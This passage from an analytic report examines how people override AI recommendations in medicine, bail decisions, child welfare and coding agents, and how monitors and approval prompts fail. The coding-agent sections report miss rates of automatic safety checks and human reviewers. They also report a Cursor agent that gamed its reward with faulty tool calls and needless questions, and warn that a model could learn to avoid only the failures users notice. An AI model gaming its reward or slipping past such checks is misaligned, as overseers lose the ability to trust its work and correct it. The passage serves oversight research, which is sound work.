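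### How far to trust a chart review

Reviewers in these studies usually agreed with each other. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. The method is consistent, but reviewers who follow the same outdated guideline will agree on the wrong answer.

Evidence of harm is a better check on the reviewers' judgement. An intensive care study by Wong, Amato and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include, found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney alerts, the figures were 30.8 and 0. This suggests that the reviewers' judgements reflected real differences in risk, although they may have judged an override more harshly if the chart showed that the patient later came to harm.

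Doctors may also record an intention in the chart and not carry it out. One of the most common reasons for an override was "will monitor", but Poly and colleagues note that there was no confirmation that the doctors had understood the danger or monitored the patient. In one case, a doctor overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had supposedly tolerated it before, and the patient developed a severe reaction with a rash.

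Results from one hospital may not apply to another. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95 percent of alerts. Reviewers found inappropriate overrides most often among allergy alerts, the type that doctors in the earlier studies had usually been right to override.

### Workload and repeated alerts

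Overrides also depend on how many alerts a doctor sees. In the Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and doctors gave no reason for 38 percent of overrides. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 78 percent of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and suspected that a growing number of alerts was one reason.

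*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that both workload and repeated exposure to alerts cause alert fatigue. A doctor who has dismissed the same warning ten times may dismiss it again without checking whether the patient's condition has changed. The override rate for that alert can therefore rise even if the alert is as accurate as before.

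Fatigue can raise or lower the override rate, depending on which response takes less effort. A tired doctor can dismiss a drug alert with a click, so fatigue produces more overrides. If an AI system drafts a diagnosis and the doctor only has to approve it, fatigue probably produces fewer. An organisation should work out whether fatigue would raise or lower its own rate before treating a change as good news.

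### Bail: comparing outcomes

In some fields, researchers can judge overrides by what happened afterwards. American judges decide whether people who have been arrested can go home before trial, and many judges see a risk score that predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large city between 2016 and 2020.

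The city's algorithm gave points for factors such as age and previous arrests. It recommended release for about 84 percent of defendants and detention for the rest. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, which came to 18 percent of all recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues wanted to know whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. A judge's misconduct rate can't answer that question by itself, because it depends partly on how many people the judge releases. A judge might override the algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient, while agreeing with it about who is most dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

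effect of a judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who releases 80 percent of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

### Misconduct is visible only after release

Bail overrides are hard to judge because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, of whom nine committed misconduct. The judge detained the other ten. The algorithm's rate would be 11 percent if none of those ten would have committed misconduct and 24 percent if all of them would have, so the judge could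 have done better or worse than the algorithm.

The gap is just as wide in the real data. Using the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants, Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

They narrowed this range by using how the court assigned cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show how almost the whole group behaves.

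When no judge released everyone in a group, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of a group see misconduct among 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it among 13 percent. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives a misconduct rate of 14 percent. Repeating this for different cut-offs on the risk score gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

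### Which judges beat the algorithm

By this method, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, a split the journal version of the study also reports. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. An estimated 69 percent of judges, with a margin of error of about 28 points, did worse than if they had picked people to release at random.

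The results depend on extending the trend correctly, but they changed little when the researchers relied less on that extension. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and made the most favourable assumption about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91 percent.

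How often judges overrode the algorithm had no clear relationship with how well they performed. Years of experience didn't predict success either. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be in the better-performing group, the only significant difference in background that the researchers found.

The better and worse judges used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

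The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

A court could not easily use this method to rank its own judges. Even with about 600 cases per judge, most of the individual estimates were too noisy to be reliable. The estimates still contained some information, because judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second.

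### When stricter advice deserves an override

The comparison at equal release rates leaves out one possible benefit of overrides. If an algorithm recommends detention too often, a judge can improve on it by releasing more people while agreeing with its ranking, but the comparison doesn't count that improvement. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports on a field experiment with another bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and finds that the tool's advice might be unnecessarily severe unless society gives enough weight to preventing new crimes. Whether a lenient override is a mistake therefore depends partly on how someone weighs a new crime against unnecessary detention.

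*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports this first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the assessment followed it 70 percent of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of judges working without it. A tool can thus have a fairly high acceptance rate without improving decisions.

Judges' readiness to override can also drift while the algorithm stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time, contrary to the growing over-reliance that many people fear.

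Reviewers can also fail to learn when to trust the AI if they see outcomes for only some of their decisions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker sees the result only after acting, like a doctor who learns whether a growth was cancerous only by taking a biopsy. Under some conditions in the model, even a perfectly rational doctor never finds out how good the AI is and keeps overruling it some of the time.

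### Child welfare: a software fault as a test

A third way to judge overrides is to see what people do when the AI is known to be wrong. A fault in a child welfare tool let researchers do this without planning an experiment.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. With a supervisor's approval, staff could still decline to investigate.

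The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had sometimes calculated scores with histories missing. Most of the scores were still correct or close. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that staff saw with the correct scores, recalculated afterwards.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override the label when it was wrong, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

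Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They were about as likely to investigate a case that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They adjusted little for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

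Staff took the tool into account but did not follow the displayed score blindly. They investigated cases with the same score at different rates. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the label, compared with 71 percent of qualifying cases afterwards.

The 57 percent does not measure how often staff missed errors. A family can need an investigation even if the label was a mistake, and staff investigated about 45 percent of all cases. The recalculated score is itself only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right.

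Outcomes after the investigations support the staff's judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. But this outcome is available only for families that staff chose to investigate, much as misconduct can be observed only among defendants whom a judge released.

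Another possible weakness is that some scores changed because officials had updated the record, for example by naming a different person as the suspected abuser. If an investigation led to the update, the recalculated score would partly reflect the decision it was being used to assess. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these updates probably had less effect on scores than the faulty queries.

They suggest that staff did well because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. People who joined later may have had less practice reading the raw records, so the 2016 and 2017 results can't show whether they would catch the same faults.

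### Overrides as a warning of AI error

If people catch some of an AI's mistakes, their overrides should cluster where it makes the most mistakes. Looking for these clusters is attractive because the organisation already has the override log and doesn't need to wait for outcomes.

The fault in Allegheny County produced this kind of pattern. Staff investigated around 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the cases whose corrected scores were that low. An analyst reviewing these investigations at the time might have found zeros in the software's inputs where the county's records showed a long history.

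Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how the retailer Alibaba used such a pattern. Software in its warehouses recommended a box size for each order but did not account for items that could be folded or squashed, so workers sometimes chose smaller boxes. Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations workers would probably overrule and changed them. Overrides fell by 19 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

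Singh and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat overrides as lessons from experts rather than failures to comply. They sort overrides by cause because each cause needs a different response.

| Cause of the override | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system does not | The patient has stopped taking a medicine | Add the missing information |
| The clinician disagrees on the same facts | A doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Reconsider the recommendation |
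| There is no time or staff | The doctor will discuss it next week | Leave it out of the data on disagreement |
| A local rule applies | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the system |
| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | A nurse has never started this treatment | Offer training or support |

This is a useful way to investigate overrides, but clinicians do not normally record which cause applied, so the system would have to infer it. The researchers work for Altitude, a company that developed the scheme in its own deployment, and have not yet published results.

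### Why a cluster can mislead

People may override the AI more often for some groups than for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An analyst who read those overrides as AI errors would conclude that the tool underestimated the risk from Black defendants. Retraining the tool to match the judges would then build their bias into it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial difference in how Allegheny's staff followed the mandatory label, so an organisation has to check its own data for such differences.

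Overrides based on private information are harder to interpret, because they can be right even when the AI made the best possible use of its inputs. Private information can also make people overconfident. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode 71 percent of a tool's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.8 percent. Their overrides helped with products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history for them, but hurt with products in decline. A cluster of overrides among the growing products would have indicated a weakness in the tool, but overriding it on declining products was the merchants' mistake.

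People may also have aims that the algorithm does not account for. Allegheny's tool predicted risk to children, but staff also had to consider whether the county had recently investigated the family and had enough staff to investigate again. Judges passing sentence may consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of another crime. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists data errors, unusual cases and a moral preference for individual justice among the reasons to let judges override an algorithm. An override made for the last reason does not show whether the prediction was accurate. Bail overrides are easier to analyse in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because judges there could legally consider only the risk of misconduct.

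Clinicians' limited skill can also make overrides misleading, a problem Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors override a recommendation to start a heart drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that learns from overrides would stop recommending the drug, even though it was the right treatment and the doctors needed training.

A low override rate doesn't prove that the AI is right either. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm advised it. Judges may therefore accept some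 recommendations that they privately doubt.

### Checking what a cluster means

A cluster of overrides, like an input alarm, needs investigation before anyone changes the AI. Suppose reviewers override 12.5 percent of outputs overall, as in the first example, but 40 percent at one clinic. If reviewers there catch errors and override correct outputs at the usual rates, the AI must be wrong in about 47 percent of that clinic's cases. If the AI is instead wrong in the usual 10 percent of cases, a 40 percent override rate would mean that reviewers there override about 36 percent of correct outputs.

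A small sample can distinguish between these explanations. The organisation draws 50 of the clinic's outputs at random, whether or not anyone overrode them, and asks experts to grade them without seeing what the reviewer decided. The experts should find about 23 errors if the AI is at fault and about five if the reviewers are.

In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes something similar for every output. A language model would score how well each recommendation fits the organisation's policies and the available evidence, and the log would store these scores alongside any override. This would cover the accepted outputs that a log of overrides leaves out. However, Tempest-Walters has not yet shown that the scores predict real outcomes, and the grading model could share the blind spots of the system it grades.

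Anyone grading an override needs the information that the reviewer had at the time. If a patient told the doctor about a bad reaction and nobody wrote it down, an expert who reads only the chart will count a good override as a mistake. Asking reviewers to add a short reason when they override preserves some of that information, unless they face so many alerts that they stop giving reasons.

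## Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

A developer who supervises a coding agent may make hundreds of decisions a day, because the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The developer can refuse, which is an override, or interrupt the agent while it works. They can also turn off the permission prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code from a period when the tool asked for approval by default. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

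| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
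| Human interventions per session inside Anthropic | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Over the same months as the fall in interventions, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled.

### What the usage figures could mean

Experienced users may turn on automatic approval because they have learned which work is safe to delegate, or because they are tired of the prompts. They may also be using a better model than when they started. Some may have wanted automatic approval all along and only later changed the setting.

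Experienced users may also differ from new users in more than experience. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users from their first session would show whether their habits changed.

The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had not stopped watching. Anthropic thinks newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the rise reflects skilled delegation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Weaker checking could also raise the interruption rate, if people who no longer read the approval prompts notice mistakes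 only when the agent is well into them. A better model should lower the rate, unless people give it harder work.

Users often interrupt coding agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32 percent of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and because they already had enough help in 7 percent. The interruption rate is as ambiguous as any other override rate unless someone records the reasons.

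If many cautious newcomers with short turns join, the median turn can stay at 45 seconds even though every existing user delegates more. The longest turns, which make up only one in 1,000, may come from ambitious work, growing trust or sessions that nobody was watching. They lengthened smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. They then shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, and new users may also explain that change.

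The figures from inside Anthropic are the best evidence of a better model or more skilled users, because weaker checking alone would not make hard tasks succeed. But they aren't conclusive. Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they succeeded, and a session with few interventions may contain mistakes that nobody found. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session, so the fall in interventions may have come mostly from easier work or from new users who brought easier work.

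A model can also need less supervision without being more accurate. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on audits of patient records and calculated what share of cases a clinician would have to review to reach 76 percent reliability. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent, but one needed a clinician to review 39 percent of its cases and the other 30 percent, because the amount of review needed depends on how well a review policy can pick out the cases the system got wrong. An organisation could measure this share at deployment as a baseline for how much human intervention the system should need.

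The work people gave Claude Code also changed, which could by itself reduce interventions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent.

The same study gives some support to skilled delegation. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice, and a gap remained when the researchers compared similar kinds of work. Sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 28 to 33 percent of the time for users with at least intermediate expertise and 15 percent for novices. However, a model rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make the user look more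 expert.

An organisation that tracks its own agents should therefore break down approvals and interruptions by task type, model version, permission setting and the user's experience.

### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic suspects that many users approve the prompts by reflex. But careful review can also produce a high approval rate. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. A user who rejects a plan may just want a different approach.

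Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command can start a long script that the user never sees.

The approval rate also depends on which prompts reach the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can act without asking, cut the number of Claude Code prompts by 84 percent. Suppose a user refuses three of every 100 prompts, and a sandbox then removes 84 harmless ones. The user now refuses three of 16, so the approval rate drops from 97 to 81 percent even though the user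 is no more careful.

Users also change which prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93 percent. Without knowing how the prompts changed, no one can tell from the rise to 97 percent whether people became less careful.

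### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic measured missed errors directly by planting one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

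The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, in which a separate model, rather than the user, checks actions, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The following breakdown comes from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so reviewers this inattentive would add almost nothing as a second safeguard.

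Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5 percent of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Planting several dangerous commands for each tester would show whether individuals become less attentive, although testers might start to expect them.

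Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, and published it to support that decision. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed, and developers probably take more care with code they own. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

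A catch rate also has to be judged together with the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The results don't include how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

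In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Such cases are harder to judge than a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

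People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who decided on each action separately blocked about 60 percent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They saw only 18 plain-language prompts, seven of which requested such actions. A developer who sees one bad command among hundreds has less reason to expect it.

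Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every prompt. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, and those people saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them.

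The 13.6 percent figure is therefore good evidence that an approval doesn't prove anyone reviewed the action, but it is a poor estimate of how often a particular team would catch errors in its own code. The team can find that out only by planting harmless errors there.

### Signs that a reviewer has stopped checking

Planted errors have to be rare, so an organisation also needs signals that it can collect every day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several:

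- **Review time.** Reviewers may be losing attention if they take less time while approving just as often, or take no longer over complex actions than simple ones.
- **Disagreement.** A reviewer who refuses less and less may be giving in to the agent, especially if the actions are getting more complex.
- **Requests for evidence.** A careful reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise.
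- **Planted errors.** Missing one is direct evidence of poor checking, and could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

This is a position paper, so it proposes these signals without testing them. They also raise problems of workplace surveillance and gaming.

Some experimental evidence supports monitoring review time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not detect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on these tasks when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Part of that difference is probably time spent fixing the defect after finding it.

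Asking people how well they checked was less useful. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Counting keystrokes would also be misleading, because participants spent 62 percent of the time without typing when they resolved the defect and 43 percent when they missed it, perhaps because a log records careful reading as inactivity.

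Review time is hard to interpret in daily work. A prompt may stay open for ten minutes because the developer went to lunch, and review time can fall for a good reason, as people learn to read familiar commands faster. It is more useful to compare how long the same person spends on simple and risky actions. If someone takes two seconds over both, they probably aren't reading either.

A visible failure seems to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a team should space out its planted errors. If it plants one just after revealing another, it will probably measure unusually alert reviewers.

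Careful review of an agent's code is a poor predictor of careful approval of its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so an organisation needs separate baselines for code review and action approval. Only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

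Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of developers who reported none. Heavier users may hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

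### Training on tired approvals

Approvals can also affect the agent if its developer trains the model on how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve plans because they sound confident, and the developer treats the approvals as evidence of good work. Training then favours confident, easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely. The model could also learn which failures users tend to notice and avoid only those.

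Suppose users approve 98 percent of harmless actions. Going by the planted-error study, they approve about 83 percent of dangerous actions early in a session and about 95 percent after 50 prompts. The gap between the approval rates for harmless and dangerous actions therefore shrinks from 15 points to three. In training, this gap provides some information about which actions to avoid, and most of that information is lost even though the overall approval rate hardly changes.

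Training on users' reactions is already normal practice. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that the coding tool Cursor uses accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Cursor's agent. The company releases a version of the model to users, converts their responses into a score and trains the model to raise that score.

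According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. But the model also learned to protect its score without doing better work. It issued faulty requests to its tools, which spared it a negative score, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor caught both behaviors. They show that a model can learn to exploit the way its developer scores user reactions, though not that approvals from tired users have damaged a model.

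Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether someone approved it, because survival reflects what users did later. But a bad edit also survives if nobody reads it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how well people were reviewing. A developer could, for example, give less weight to approvals from long sessions or train only on actions that an expert examined afterwards.

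Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that about a third of the practitioners they surveyed had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21 percent approved them by default. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If a tool offered to stop asking after ten quick approvals, it might make permanent a habit that came from fatigue.

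### When software approves the actions

Many developers no longer see most approval prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and by 12 November new interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A chart of automatically approved sessions would jump at the switch even if users' habits stayed the same, so a team that tracks approvals needs a new baseline from that date.

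In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project normally go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. When this model blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

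OpenAI's Codex has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, with no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

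Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times. With the automatic check, people make three decisions instead of 720, even though the coding agent attempts dangerous actions just as often. Those three may be the hardest, and they go to people who get little practice, as Bainbridge feared. To see how the agent is doing, an organisation has to log what happens around the automatic check.

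| Event | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The action, the reason, the version of the check and what the agent did next | Dangerous attempts, false alarms and attempts to get around a block |
| Appeal | Whether the user allowed the action, ran it themselves or switched the check off | Blocks that users think are wrong |
| Reversal | Who undid an approved action, how soon and why | Harm that the check missed |
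| Later repair | The fault, its cost and the agent action that caused it | Harm that nobody noticed at first |

Blocks are easy to count but hard to interpret. At Gusto, an American payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions had at least one. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but some blocks may have stopped harmless actions. A rise in blocks could mean the agent has become more reckless, the check has become stricter, or people are giving the agent riskier work.

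Monitoring can easily miss a user's override of a blocked action. Anthropic designed its auto mode check never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A log of the check's decisions would show the block but not what the user did next. Trębacz and colleagues track user overrides along with approval rates, delays and the commands that the system flags most often.

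A team can also grade a random sample of the check's decisions, but this works much better for blocks than for approvals. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the check and 100 of them are dangerous. At the error rates from Anthropic's earlier tests, the check would stop 83 of the dangerous actions and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones. A sample of 100 blocks would include about 17 justified ones, enough to roughly estimate the share of blocks that are justified. But the 17 missed dangerous actions would be among some 99,500 approved ones, so a grader would have to read nearly 6,000 approvals, on average, to find one.

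The team therefore also needs to test the check with planted errors, using a saved set of dangerous actions that are never carried out. The check is itself a hosted model, so the team should rerun the set whenever the vendor updates it. Before release, Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, and it stopped 90 percent of them.

Reversals and repairs come closer to measuring real harm, but they have to be compared fairly. Faults in code from January have had longer to surface than faults in code from June, so a team could count only repairs made within 30 days of each change. The team also has to divide by the right total. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared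 with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not give the share of all sessions that were flagged. If 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automatic ones were flagged, such harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automatic ones, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

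A pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase, can be rejected without a human overriding the agent. *Why Nearly Half of Agentic Pull Requests Get Rejected* (2026) reports that among rejected fixes by four coding agents, the most common specific reason was inactivity, at 17 percent, where the proposal expired without anyone judging it.

Accepted pull requests may also have had little review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests that projects accepted in May and June 2026. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 44 percent of them had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33 percent for Claude Code to 88 percent for Cursor. The sample is small, and some developers may have read the code before submitting it. Still, a team that switches tools should expect its review habits to change.

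Reversals and repairs also depend on someone noticing the fault. If people read less of the agent's work, the counts of both can fall even as faults increase. As a safeguard, an expert can read a few randomly chosen sessions in full each month, using the raw record of the agent's actions because the agent's own summary may leave out its failures.

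## What the law requires to be recorded

Companies that use coding agents decide for themselves which approvals and interruptions to log. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how many miles the cars had driven autonomously and how often that driving had ended in a disengagement, until it abolished the reports in April 2026. A disengagement happens when the software gives up control or a person takes it. Those in which the test driver takes over are overrides, so the reports were a rare public record of people overriding an AI system.

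### Why miles per disengagement misled

Under the legal definition given in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, describes a broader rule in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, under which companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies might therefore have differed on whether to count a disengagement when a driver took over near a school just to be safe.

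Miles per disengagement was easy to calculate, and journalists used it to rank the companies as if all miles were equally difficult. In the table, two hypothetical companies run identical software, which disengages once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 2,000 miles in cities.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| City miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
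| Motorway disengagements | 4 | 1 |
| City disengagements | 10 | 40 |
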